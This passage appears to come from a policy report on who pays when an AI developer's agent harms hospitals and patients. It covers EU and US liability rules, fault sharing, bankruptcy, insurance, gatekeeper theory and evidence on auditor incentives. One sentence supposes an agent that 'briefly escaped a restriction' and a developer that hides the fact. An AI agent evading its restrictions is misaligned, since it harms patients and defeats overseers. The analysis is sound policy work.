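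Under a separate rule in the directive, an online platform where *consumers* buy from traders has a distributor's duties if an average consumer would think that the platform itself, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. That rule doesn't fit a catalogue for hospitals very well, but that doesn't help C much, because a platform that actually acts as a distributor or importer is liable as one.

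C could also be liable for a component. A *related service* is a digital service that a product needs in order to perform one of its functions, and the directive treats it as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control. Ordinary internet access doesn't count. A patient could argue that C's hosting is a related service because the agent can't run without it, but the hosting worked. The argument would be much stronger if C had supplied a safety filter that failed. Microsoft, for example, applies its own content filters by default to many language models in its catalogue, including partners' models.

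The verifying listing doesn't by itself make C a possible defendant. It might still help a patient prove that the agent was defective, because courts must consider how a product was presented when they decide how much safety people were entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, and the defendant must then disprove it. Contract terms can't limit what the patient recovers.

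The directive doesn't list certifiers, so E could be liable under it only if it also took on one of the listed roles. A "tested by E" seal doesn't suggest that E made the agent. Patients can still sue a careless certifier under national law, as the women with PIP implants did. Hospitals must also sue under national law, even against D, because the directive compensates only human beings. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not damage to property used exclusively for work, damage to data used for work, or pure economic loss.

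### What the wording changes for hospitals and patients

Suppose that C sells the agent under D's name, that the safeguards fail, and that C's staff didn't know they would.

| Claimant | Quoting listing | Verifying listing |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital that relied on the listing | Weak claim, because C reported D's words accurately | Good claim if C tested carelessly or not at all, though the contract may cap it |
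| Injured American patient | Must show that the agent is a product and that C sold it | The same claim, plus one for C's own statement if the hospital relied on it |
| Injured patient in the EU | C is liable if it imported the agent, or if it is a distributor and can't name a liable business or its supplier | The same, plus a possible claim under national law for careless verification |

If a patient wins damages from C, the hospital may have to reimburse C. Microsoft's terms define "high-risk use" as any use in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, which would probably include running an agent on a hospital network. The customer must reimburse Microsoft for claims that arise from such use, even claims that Microsoft was negligent, and the usual caps on liability don't apply. If C had the same clause and a patient won $5 million from it, C could demand the $5 million from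 the hospital.

American courts read such clauses narrowly, but this one expressly mentions negligence, so a court might well enforce it against a large hospital with its own lawyers. The hospital's best argument would be that the clause covers only carelessness in designing or providing the service, not a false claim of verification.

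## Who pays when the developer cannot?

A developer's insolvency does not give anyone a new claim against the evaluator or the cloud provider. A hospital that had no case against the cloud provider before the developer became insolvent still has none afterwards. Insolvency can increase the amount that the evaluator or cloud provider has to pay, but only if that party is already liable. The size of the increase depends mainly on how the law divides a loss among several wrongdoers.

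### Dividing a billion-dollar loss

Suppose all the victims have valid claims against all three companies, and a jury puts 70 per cent of the fault on D, 20 per cent on E and 10 per cent on C. D then owes $700 million but can pay only $300 million, and E owes $200 million but can pay only $10 million. Both are *judgment-proof*, meaning that their assets and insurance cannot cover the damages they owe.

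Under *proportionate liability*, each wrongdoer pays only for its own share of the fault. C pays $100 million, and the victims bear the $590 million that D and E can't pay. Under *joint and several liability*, the victims can collect the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers. C pays $690 million and can ask D and E to reimburse it, but they have nothing left.

| Rule | D pays | E pays | C pays | Victims collect |
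|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is not liable at all | $300 million | $10 million | $0 | $310 million |
| Proportionate liability | $300 million | $10 million | $100 million | $410 million |
| 1995 securities act, if C did not act knowingly | $300 million | $10 million | $150 million | $460 million |
| Joint and several liability | $300 million | $10 million | $690 million | $1 billion |

Proportionate liability gives C a strong reason to blame the companies that can't pay. Every percentage point of fault that C's lawyers shift to D saves C $10 million and costs the victims the same amount.

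The third row treats the whole loss as a fraud claim by investors under Rule 10b-5. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, defendants that didn't act knowingly have proportionate liability but must cover part of what the others can't pay. C's part would be 10 per cent of the missing $590 million, or $59 million, but the act caps this extra payment at half of C's original share, so C adds $50 million.

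If C knew that the statement was false, it is jointly and severally liable. If C was only reckless, it is usually still liable for fraud, but not for the whole loss. The investors can therefore recover $540 million more from C if it knew than if it was reckless. The jury has to decide what C knew and what share of the fault it bears, but under the act no one may tell the jury how its answers will affect the damages.

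Small investors can recover more. If an individual's net worth is below $200,000 and the damages exceed a tenth of it, even a defendant that didn't act knowingly must cover everything the others can't pay. Someone with a net worth of $150,000 who lost $20,000 would recover the full $20,000 from C and the others, while a pension fund would recover 46 cents on the dollar. Many people of modest means don't qualify, because Congress hasn't raised the limit since 1995 and net worth includes the value of the investor's home.

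False statements in a prospectus fall under a harsher rule. Section 11 makes the defendants jointly and severally liable even if they acted honestly, and the U.S. Code extends the more lenient 1995 rule only to outside directors, though the usual limits on experts' and underwriters' liability still apply. This matters in the litigation over Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG, Underwriters, Leaders Stay in Silicon Valley Bank Suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge refused in June 2025 to dismiss claims against the bank's auditor, KPMG, and underwriters including Goldman Sachs. KTMC, a law firm for the investors, says those claims arise under the Securities Act, which contains section 11.

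Congress wrote a similar rule for computer failures in the Y2K Act of 1999, which dealt with software that couldn't handle the year 2000. Its text in the U.S. Code required a solvent defendant to pay its percentage of the unpaid share, or one and a half times that amount if it had been reckless. A reckless C would pay $188.5 million under that formula. The act didn't cover personal injuries, though, so it wouldn't have helped D's patients.

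### What a patient can collect in different states

State laws differ sharply on how to divide damages for injured patients. Suppose a patient has $600,000 in medical bills, $400,000 in lost earnings and $1 million in damages for pain. C was careless and bears 10 per cent of the fault, and neither D nor E can pay anything.

| State | What C must cover | C pays |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | The whole loss | $2 million |
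| California | All the financial losses, but only its share of the damages for pain | $1.1 million |
| Illinois | All the medical bills, but only its share of everything else, because its fault is below 25 per cent | $740,000 |
| Texas | Only its share, because its fault is not above 50 per cent | $200,000 |
| Florida | Only its share | $200,000 |

The type of claim can matter as much as the state. California's limit on damages for pain doesn't protect deliberate wrongdoers, and Florida's rule doesn't cover intentional wrongs, so C might have to pay the full $2 million if it knowingly helped D commit fraud. California courts have held everyone in a defective product's chain of distribution jointly liable for all the harm it causes. If a court treated C as a seller of the agent, as in *Bolger*, C could owe $2 million even if it hadn't been careless.

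European patients usually don't face this problem. Under the new product liability directive, a patient can collect the full loss from any business that is liable for it. English law also generally makes wrongdoers who cause the same damage jointly liable.

### What D's bankruptcy changes

When D files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay halts lawsuits against it. The stay usually protects only D, so the victims can keep suing E and C. But in *A.H. Robins v. Piccinin* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed a judge to halt suits against other defendants in unusual circumstances, such as when the bankrupt company has promised to reimburse a defendant in full. C's reimbursement agreement with D might therefore delay the suit against C, even if D never reimburses it.

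C might prefer to buy permanent protection. The Sackler family, which owned the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, offered up to $6 billion towards the company's bankruptcy plan in return for an end to opioid suits against them. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a bankruptcy court can't impose such a release on victims who don't agree to it. If C offered $200 million towards D's bankruptcy plan on the same condition, a hospital could refuse and keep its claim against C. The Court didn't define what counts as agreement, and it left open whether a plan could release third parties if it paid the victims in full.

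Justice Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the decision would deprive opioid victims of the Sacklers' money. That didn't happen in Purdue's case. The family later offered up to $7 billion, and in November 2025 a judge approved a plan that let people who rejected the release keep their right to sue. But the Sacklers were very rich and faced thousands of claims, whereas a third party with a good defence might withdraw its offer.

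Bankruptcy law also decides who gets D's $300 million. Lenders with a claim on particular assets get paid first from those assets, and C could be one of them if it financed D's chips. Shareholders who sue over the price they paid for their shares get paid after D's ordinary creditors, including hospitals and injured patients. If those creditors took all $300 million, investors would collect only $160 million under the 1995 act. C would still pay $150 million, because the cap on its extra payment doesn't change when D pays less.

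The trustee who takes over D's affairs can also sue E and share the proceeds among D's creditors. D was E's client, so the trustee doesn't have to satisfy section 552 or New York's near-privity test. But the claim may fail if D took part in the wrongdoing. Refco, a large American broker, collapsed in 2005 after its managers hid hundreds of millions of dollars of bad debts. Its trustee sued KPMG and others, and New York's highest court ruled against him in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010). The court treated the managers' fraud as Refco's own, so the trustee couldn't recover from outsiders who had allegedly helped with it or carelessly missed it. New York makes an exception only if the managers totally abandoned the company's interests, for instance by stealing from it.

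If D's executives lied about E's test to win hospital contracts, that exception probably wouldn't apply, because the lies were meant to help D. New Jersey courts are more willing to let a trustee sue a careless auditor. In England, a company's claim has a better chance if the company had honest directors whom the fraudster deceived. None of these rules stops a hospital from bringing its own claim, since the hospital did nothing wrong.

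### Indemnities and insurance

Evaluators and cloud companies often ask a developer for an *indemnity*, a promise to reimburse them if somebody sues. This works well when the developer is solvent. If C has paid $690 million and D is bankrupt, C becomes one more creditor of a company that can't pay its debts in full. If C's lawsuit is still undecided, C may get nothing, because bankruptcy courts must reject a reimbursement claim from someone who shares the debtor's liability when the amount still depends on future events.

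In an investor suit, E may also have trouble enforcing an indemnity from D. *Allocation of Damages Under the Federal Securities Laws*, an older law journal article, describes courts as increasingly hostile to indemnity contracts in securities cases, because such contracts shift the entire loss from one wrongdoer to another. E would be safer if D put money aside with a bank or bought insurance that named E, but a small evaluator may not have the bargaining power to demand either.

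D's insurance could be far too small to cover the claims. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, the same amount that D can pay in the example.

E's policies could have gaps even without any AI-specific terms. General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage but often excludes professional mistakes, while professional liability insurance covers those mistakes but often excludes physical injuries. If a patient is hurt after a careless safety test, neither policy might cover the injury. Henson finds that the usual policies also tend not to cover mental and emotional harm, a gap that would matter more for a chatbot than for an agent on a hospital network.

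Insurers have begun to exclude AI directly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' policies, which removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. E could argue that it only tested D's agent, but the hospital used the agent, so the exclusion might still apply. Such an exclusion could remove nearly all of an AI evaluator's cover, but only part of an ordinary accounting firm's.

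These exclusions aren't in every policy, and a few insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures, typically with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Insurers also generally refuse to pay for deliberate fraud, so evidence that E committed it could leave E's victims with nothing to collect.

### What third parties have paid after other collapses

No court appears to have made an outsider pay the unpaid debts of a failed AI developer. Payments by outsiders after frauds in other industries give some idea of the sums, although most were settlements and didn't establish liability.

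The largest came from the banks that served Allen Stanford, a Texan financier who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit through his bank in Antigua. About 18,000 investors lost roughly $5 billion when the scheme collapsed in 2009. In 2023 five banks agreed to pay about $1.6 billion in total:

- TD Bank: $1.205 billion
- Société Générale's Swiss private bank: $157 million
- Trustmark: $100 million
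- Independent Bank: $100 million
- HSBC: $40 million

All five denied wrongdoing. An Ontario judge cleared TD of negligence in 2021 after a full trial, but two years later the bank paid more than $1 billion in the United States. Texas law probably explains much of the difference. The state's securities act lets investors sue someone who recklessly helped with a fraud, and it makes the helper jointly and severally liable. A bank that went to trial therefore risked paying for much more than its own share of the fault.

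D's investors might not be able to sue together under that law. Federal law blocks most large class actions under state law that allege fraud over nationally traded shares. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the Stanford investors proceed because their certificates weren't nationally traded. Investors in a developer that hasn't gone public would have a better chance of doing the same.

Walgreens is a closer match for C's role as a reseller. The pharmacy chain offered blood tests by Theranos, a startup with unreliable technology, in about 40 of its stores. Theranos dissolved in 2018, and in 2023 Walgreens agreed to pay $44 million to settle claims by customers who had bought the tests. The customers alleged that Walgreens had ignored warning signs, which Walgreens denied. Walgreens had also put $140 million into the partnership. It sued Theranos to get that money back and reportedly settled for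 less than $30 million. A cloud company that invests in a developer and resells its models could also lose money on both its investment and customer claims.

The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of a fraud that took about $8 billion from customers. The customers sued many of the people and firms that had worked for FTX or promoted it. The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million to settle* (2026) reports that three defendants agreed to settle in May 2026: the law firm Fenwick & West for $54 million, the auditor Prager Metis for $11.75 million, and the former basketball player Udonis Haslem, who had promoted FTX, for $420,000. The total is less than 1 per cent of what customers lost to the fraud. Fenwick denies wrongdoing and still faces a separate $525 million suit.

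The judge hadn't approved the settlements when the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation issued its *Transfer Order* in August 2026. Some customers had objected, and the panel sent their separate suits against Fenwick and eleven people allegedly employed by Prager Metis to the same judge in Florida. One of those people, Francis Decker, led the FTX audits. In April 2026 the SEC barred Decker from practising before it as an accountant, though he can apply for reinstatement after two years, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Settles with Audit Partner for Failures Related to FTX Audit* (2026). The SEC found that Decker didn't understand FTX or the crypto markets well enough to audit the company. Decker neither admitted nor denied the findings. An accounting firm that audits an AI developer without anyone who understands the developer's models would invite the same criticism.

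FTX's promoters have mostly done well in court. In May 2025 the judge dismissed 12 of the 14 claims against one group of them, including conspiracy and aiding and abetting, but let two state securities claims continue (*In re FTX Cryptocurrency Exchange Collapse Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). The customers' lawyer told Claims Journal (2025) that the surviving Florida claim doesn't require proof that the promoters knew about the fraud. That claim concerns unregistered securities, so it wouldn't help a hospital that had bought software.

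Customers also sued firms that had invested in FTX, including Sequoia Capital and Thoma Bravo, alleging that they enabled Bankman-Fried (ABI, *FTX's Celebrity, VC Backers to Face Consolidated Suits in Miami*). Neither firm is among the 18 settling defendants listed by The Block, and no court appears to have decided whether they are liable.

FTX is unusual because the bankrupt company could pay so much. Fenwick & West (2025) argued in a court filing that customers had nothing left to recover from anyone else, since the bankruptcy plan promised full payment plus 9 per cent interest. But the plan valued customers' crypto at its low price in November 2022. The settlement proposal uses prices from May 2026 and then subtracts whatever each customer gets from the bankruptcy.

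D's victims would probably recover less than FTX's creditors did. FTX had bought assets that later rose in value, including a stake in Anthropic that its estate sold for about $1.3 billion. D's main asset would be its model, which would probably lose value after disrupting several hospitals.

### When the assurer cannot pay either

Even a very large assurer can run out of money. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron went bankrupt. Enron's shareholders collected about $7.2 billion in settlements, of which three banks paid more than $6 billion and Andersen's American firm paid only $72.5 million.

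E has far less than Andersen had, and its $10 million may shrink before any victim sees it. Many professional policies deduct lawyers' bills from the amount available for damages, so a $10 million policy pays only $6 million if E's defence costs $4 million. Victims usually can't collect the rest from E's owners or donors. They can sue employees for their own carelessness, as the FTX customers are trying to do, but a tester's savings won't cover much of a $200 million share. (Having so little to lose may also weaken E's incentive to test carefully.)

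E's files might still help the investors prove that C knew the safety claim was false, and E might hand them over in exchange for a cheap settlement. But that settlement could be expensive for the investors. Under the 1995 act, a settlement reduces the judgment by E's share of the fault or the amount E paid, whichever is greater. If E settles for its $10 million, the judgment falls by $200 million. If C knew the claim was false, it would then pay $500 million instead of $690 million, and the investors would collect $810 million instead of the full $1 billion. They might do better to demand E's files through the court and keep E in the case.

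## Does third-party liability make safety claims more accurate?

Making evaluators and cloud providers pay compensates people who have already been hurt. It could also make future safety claims more accurate, if evaluators tested harder and cloud providers pressed developers to tell the truth. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI. Economists have studied similar rules for lenders, pollution auditors and rating agencies, and found that liability sometimes helps and sometimes backfires.

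### Why a company that can't pay takes too little care

Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm and has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Precautions that cost $4 million would halve that chance. They prevent $5 million of harm on average, so they are worth taking.

For a company that can pay for the whole accident, the precautions save $5 million in expected damages, so it takes them. A company with only $30 million can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders. The precautions save it only 5 per cent of $30 million, or $1.5 million, so it is better off skipping them. Shavell (1986) worked out the general version of this result in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. D is in the same position, with only $300 million to cover a loss of $1 billion.

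The poorer company also has too strong an incentive to sell a dangerous product. It expects to lose $3 million from accidents that cause $10 million of harm on average, so it would release the product for a profit of $5 million.

These figures assume the company pays for every accident it causes. If it pays only when it was careless, the precautions are worth more to it, because a careful company owes nothing even if an accident happens.

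| Company's assets | Precautions save it, if it pays for every accident | Precautions save it, if it pays only when careless | Does it spend the $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | No |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | Only under the carelessness rule |
| $100 million | $5 million | $10 million | Yes |

Insurance could close the gap, but the company has little reason to buy it. If the company with $30 million insured itself for $100 million, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. Compulsory insurance avoids this problem, and it encourages care if the insurer can base the premium on how careful the company is. If the insurer can't, the company has even less to lose from an accident than it did without insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached the same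 conclusion. An insurer could easily check whether D had installed a filter, but would have more trouble judging how good D's testers were.

Shavell also considered making other parties liable, which reduces risk to the extent that they have their own assets at stake and can control the company that causes the harm. E has few assets. If careful testing removed a 10 per cent chance of E losing its $10 million, the testing would be worth $1 million to E. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would just about justify a moderate (AAL-2) audit, but not a high-level one. C has plenty of assets, but it may not be able to control D.

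### Who makes a good gatekeeper?

A *gatekeeper* is a third party whose approval or service a company needs, and who can therefore block misconduct by refusing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such people liable for wrongs they didn't commit. Broadly, his answer was that it makes sense when:

- penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter the misconduct;
- gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to prevent it;
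- they can stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather go elsewhere;
- legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The developer's shortage of money is a good reason to think that penalties on the developer won't be enough to make its safety claims accurate. Third parties have mixed incentives. The evaluator wants a reputation for honesty but depends on the developer for access, and often for its fee. The cloud provider earns more when the developer's agent sells.

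E is better than C at detecting a false claim because testing models is its business, though a short test from outside will miss most deliberate concealment. C knows how much computing power D uses but doesn't normally inspect what its customers run. As a reseller, however, C can test the agent directly. Only a handful of C's cloud customers train frontier models, and their contracts are large enough to pay for checking their safety statements. Checking the statements of all its thousands of customers would be far too expensive.

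The cloud provider has much more power than the evaluator to stop the developer. The evaluator can refuse to write a favourable report, but the developer could release the agent without one or find a more accommodating evaluator. The cloud provider can remove the agent from its catalogue or refuse to supply more machines. The developer could move to another cloud, but not quickly if it had made a long-term spending commitment like Anthropic's to Amazon. But no single cloud company could take Anthropic's models off the market, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell them.

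One obvious response is to have C require a proper outside test before it sells the agent, which would combine E's knowledge with C's power. American regulators already use large companies in this way. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article, describes rules that require companies to reserve a contractual right to inspect their business partners and to put pressure on those that break the law. It warns that a badly designed system creates "unaccountable authority". Cloud companies pose this danger because some of them sell their own models and could use a safety complaint to hold back a competitor.

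Two gatekeepers can also miss a check that falls between their roles, which *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) lists among several familiar weaknesses. For example, E might assume that C has checked which version is on sale, while C assumes that E has.

### When a liable lender makes accidents more likely

Some cloud companies also finance developers, and economists disagree about the effects of making financiers pay for accidents. Pitchford (1995) showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* that making a lender fully liable can cause more accidents.

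Suppose that, with the same accident and the same $4 million precautions, the company's owners keep $84 million after repaying their lender if there is no accident, and nothing if there is one. The precautions are then worth 5 per cent of $84 million, or $4.2 million, to the owners, so they take them.

Now suppose the lender must pay the victims $100 million after an accident. Even if it expects the owners to be careful, it faces a 5 per cent chance of having to pay. To cover that risk, it must collect about $5.3 million more when there is no accident. The owners then keep only $78.7 million if there is no accident, and still nothing if there is one. Because they have less to lose from an accident, precautions save them only about $3.9 million, and they stop taking precautions. A lender that expects this will charge even more.

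Pitchford found that partial liability works better. In this example, the lender could owe up to about $76 million before its extra charge discouraged the owners from taking the precautions. A rule requiring owners to invest enough of their own money in the company would be equally efficient in Pitchford's model, though the lender might then pay the victims less.

The result depends on strong assumptions, which Bellon (2021) sets out in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*: the loan contract can't specify what precautions the borrower must take, any accident bankrupts the borrower, and competition leaves lenders no profit to absorb the extra cost. If the lender can see what the borrower does, it can make the precautions a condition of the loan. A lender with enough bargaining power can offer a discount for years without accidents, which gives the borrower's owners more to lose. Pitchford (2001),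 in a reply to critics also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, accepted that a lender's bargaining power and wealth weaken the perverse effect.

Lenders can also learn from small accidents that don't bankrupt anyone, and charge more after each one. This works only if the borrower can't hide the accidents and if the same precautions prevent both small and large ones. Neither condition is certain to hold for AI. D might not tell C that its agent had briefly escaped a restriction, and a filter that stops the agent from leaking a patient's address may do nothing to stop it from disabling a network.

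Bellon tested the theory on American factories. In 1990 a federal appeals court covering Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled that a lender with a claim on a polluted site could owe the cleanup costs merely because it could influence how the borrower treated hazardous waste. Congress abolished that standard in 1996. Bellon compared factories in those three states with factories elsewhere, before and after the change.

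After the lenders were relieved of liability, pollution on the factories' sites rose by 13.7 per cent relative to factories elsewhere, and the factories became 17.5 per cent more likely to commit at least one environmental violation. Pollution should have fallen if Pitchford's effect had been the stronger one. Production didn't change, and neither did emissions from chimneys, which the cleanup law didn't cover. The increase in pollution was larger at companies that were close to bankruptcy or heavily in debt, where a lender has most reason to worry and most influence. A 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* puts the fall in spending on pollution-control technology at 14.7 per cent. It also finds that lenders exposed to liability charged more, which gave borrowers a financial reason to improve.

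This is the best evidence for making a cloud company liable when it finances a developer. It suggests that a worried financier can change how a company behaves without running it. But a bank can send an inspector to count leaking drums, and C has no equally simple way to check whether D's safeguards work. The banks were also liable for the pollution itself, whereas a rule that made C liable only for false statements might lead D to say less about its agent without making the agent any safer.

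### Honest clients may leave first

Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) examines a different problem with raising prices. Suppose E has ten clients, one of which is hiding a dangerous flaw, and E can't tell which. A new liability rule adds $6 million to E's expected costs, so E raises every client's fee by $600,000.

The nine honest developers might decide that a report isn't worth the fee and publish their own test results instead. That would leave E with only the dishonest developer, which stays because an undeserved favorable report could win it contracts worth far more than the fee.

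But liability also gives E a reason to look harder. If E finds the flaw, it can drop the dishonest client and charge the others less. Hamdani argues that the right amount of liability depends on the balance between these two effects. So making E pay more helps most where extra effort is likely to expose a liar, and does the most harm where even a diligent evaluator can't tell a liar from an honest developer.

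Honest AI developers can easily opt out of outside testing where it is voluntary. The large developers covered by the Illinois audit law won't have that choice, but a higher fee would barely affect them, while it would affect a small startup. METR charges no fee that it could raise, so it might respond to greater liability by evaluating fewer models.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There are ways besides liability to make an assurer more honest. A large experiment in India tested audits in which the audited company no longer chose or paid its auditor.

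In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, factories with a high potential for pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory normally hires its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something else. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly picked about half for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. For those factories, they:

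- assigned each one an auditor at random;
- paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year, when other factories reported paying about 24,000;
- sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, paid the more accurate auditors up to 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the factories largely misreported pollution. They put 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, but when engineers measured the same factories, 59 per cent were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The usual fee was too low to cover collecting and analysing the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken any.

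Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. It is therefore unlikely that the improvement came from the researchers finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. It makes sense that the dirtiest factories accounted for most of it, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of roughly one factory in ten.

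This experiment supports changing how assurers are chosen, paid and checked, but it offers no direct evidence about liability because no auditor was sued. Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

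AI auditing still looks more like the old system in Gujarat, because developers will choose and pay their own auditors even under the Illinois law. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same complaint about proposals for licensed private verifiers. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and far fewer evaluators can test a frontier model well.

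Checking the auditors would also be harder than in Gujarat, where engineers typically returned ten days later and measured the same pollutant at the same outlet. If a second team gets past D's safeguards after E failed to, E may have been careless, the second team may have been cleverer or luckier, or D may have changed the model in between. Some parts of E's work are as easy to check as a pollution reading, such as whether it ran all 10,000 attempts it reported and which version it tested. Random checks of those facts could catch an evaluator that invents results, but they wouldn't show whether it had chosen good tests.

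An honest report also might not change what D does. The factories' regulator could cut off their electricity, but D would face only modest fines under the new state laws. For the report to change its behavior, D would also have to care about how its customers react.

### What rating agencies did when Congress raised their liability

The closest evidence about liability itself comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which exposed rating agencies to section 11. The act also made fraud suits easier by letting investors base a claim on an agency's knowing or reckless failure to conduct a reasonable investigation, and it helped the Securities and Exchange Commission punish agencies.

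*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) examines 26,625 ratings of American corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012. If liability had made the rating agencies more careful, their ratings should have become more accurate. But an agency could also protect itself just by rating everything lower, because investors sue over a high rating on a bond that defaults, not over a low rating on a bond that turns out to be sound.

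The results fit the second explanation better. After adjusting for companies' finances, the odds of a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high after the act. The odds of a false warning, meaning a low rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors seem to have noticed, because a downgrade cut a bond's price by an average of 1.02 per cent before the act but only 0.65 per cent afterwards.

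Dimitrov and colleagues could count false warnings but not the false assurances that Congress wanted to prevent, because no bond in their sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating. The years they compared also included a financial crisis and a recovery. The raw share of false warnings fell from 45 to 39 per cent, and the increase appears only after they adjust for companies' stronger finances. They also left out the complex mortgage securities whose ratings had done the most damage, and they warn that their findings may not apply to such products.

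Other studies have reached different results. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, found that ratings became more informative after the act, except when the asset was highly complex. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable, which is hard to reconcile with the agency lowering its ratings across the board. The effect of liability probably depends on how easily an outsider can assess the thing being rated. A frontier model is much closer in this respect to a complex mortgage security than to a state government's budget, so liability may not make AI safety claims more accurate.

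Cautious ratings also affected the rated companies. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the act than similar companies with no rating, which they attribute to fear of another downgrade. Sound companies suffered along with weak ones, much as in Hamdani's theory.

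An AI evaluator faces equally one-sided penalties, because nobody is likely to sue E for warning that D's safeguards might fail when they would have held. Greater liability could therefore lead E to write "we cannot rule out serious harm" about every model it tests. That warning would almost always be true, but it wouldn't help a hospital choose which agent to buy.

Some pessimism would be worthwhile, because a false warning about D's agent might delay a sale by a few months, whereas a false assurance could contribute to a $1 billion loss. But the warning is useful only if E gives it more often for dangerous agents than for safe ones, which requires better testing.

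Liability may lead to better testing or just to more pessimistic reports, depending on how clearly a careful test is defined. In Shavell's model, the carelessness rule works well because a company knows that it will owe nothing if it takes the required precautions. E can't know that while evaluators have no agreed standards, since a court might later decide that E should have tested for four weeks instead of two. Until there are such standards, adding a paragraph of warnings will often protect E more cheaply than testing for another two weeks.

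## Which reforms have been proposed?

Reformers disagree about whether auditors and evaluators should face more liability or less. Some would shield developers that pass an approved audit from liability, or shield the auditors. Others would hold auditors liable for false claims even if they had been careful, or would rely on insurance instead. Most proposals for cloud companies focus on checking customers and cutting off dangerous ones rather than compensating victims. None of these proposals was in force in early December 2026.

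### A liability shield for certified developers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has argued for "regulatory markets", in which the government would license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version. As *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains, developers that met the standards of at least one licensed body would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. That might not help D much, because the agent hurt patients by acting on its own, not because a hospital misused it.

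The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers, and sponsored California's SB 813, which originally offered much wider protection from liability. Under that version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. If one of them had certified an AI product before it caused personal injury or property damage, anyone sued over that harm would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

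If E had been a designated certifier and had approved D's agent, injured patients could have recovered nothing from D, C or the hospital, even if all three had been careless. The bill's only sanction for E was the loss of its designation. Clinics that lost only bookings could still have sued, because the defence didn't cover pure economic loss.

The committee objected that a company using a certified product would be better off not looking for dangers, since it could be liable only for intentional misconduct. It also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that independent experts can keep standards up to date better than a traditional agency. That is a good argument for private certifiers, but it doesn't explain why a certified developer should not have to compensate people it carelessly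 injures. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a developer can already tell a court that it met a good standard.

The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had been careful, which patients could rebut with evidence. The legislature later removed the presumption too. Newsom signed the bill, SB 813, without either protection on September 9, 2026, although AI Frontiers describes it as having failed. Connecticut's pilot is closer to the original idea, because certification by one of up to five approved bodies would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

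The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments to California policymakers, makes a more general case for keeping liability. It argues that damages rise automatically with the danger, even if nobody writing the rules foresaw it. The comments would let D, C and the hospital divide liability among themselves by contract, except for harm to outsiders such as patients, who had no chance to negotiate.

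### Immunity for federally licensed auditors

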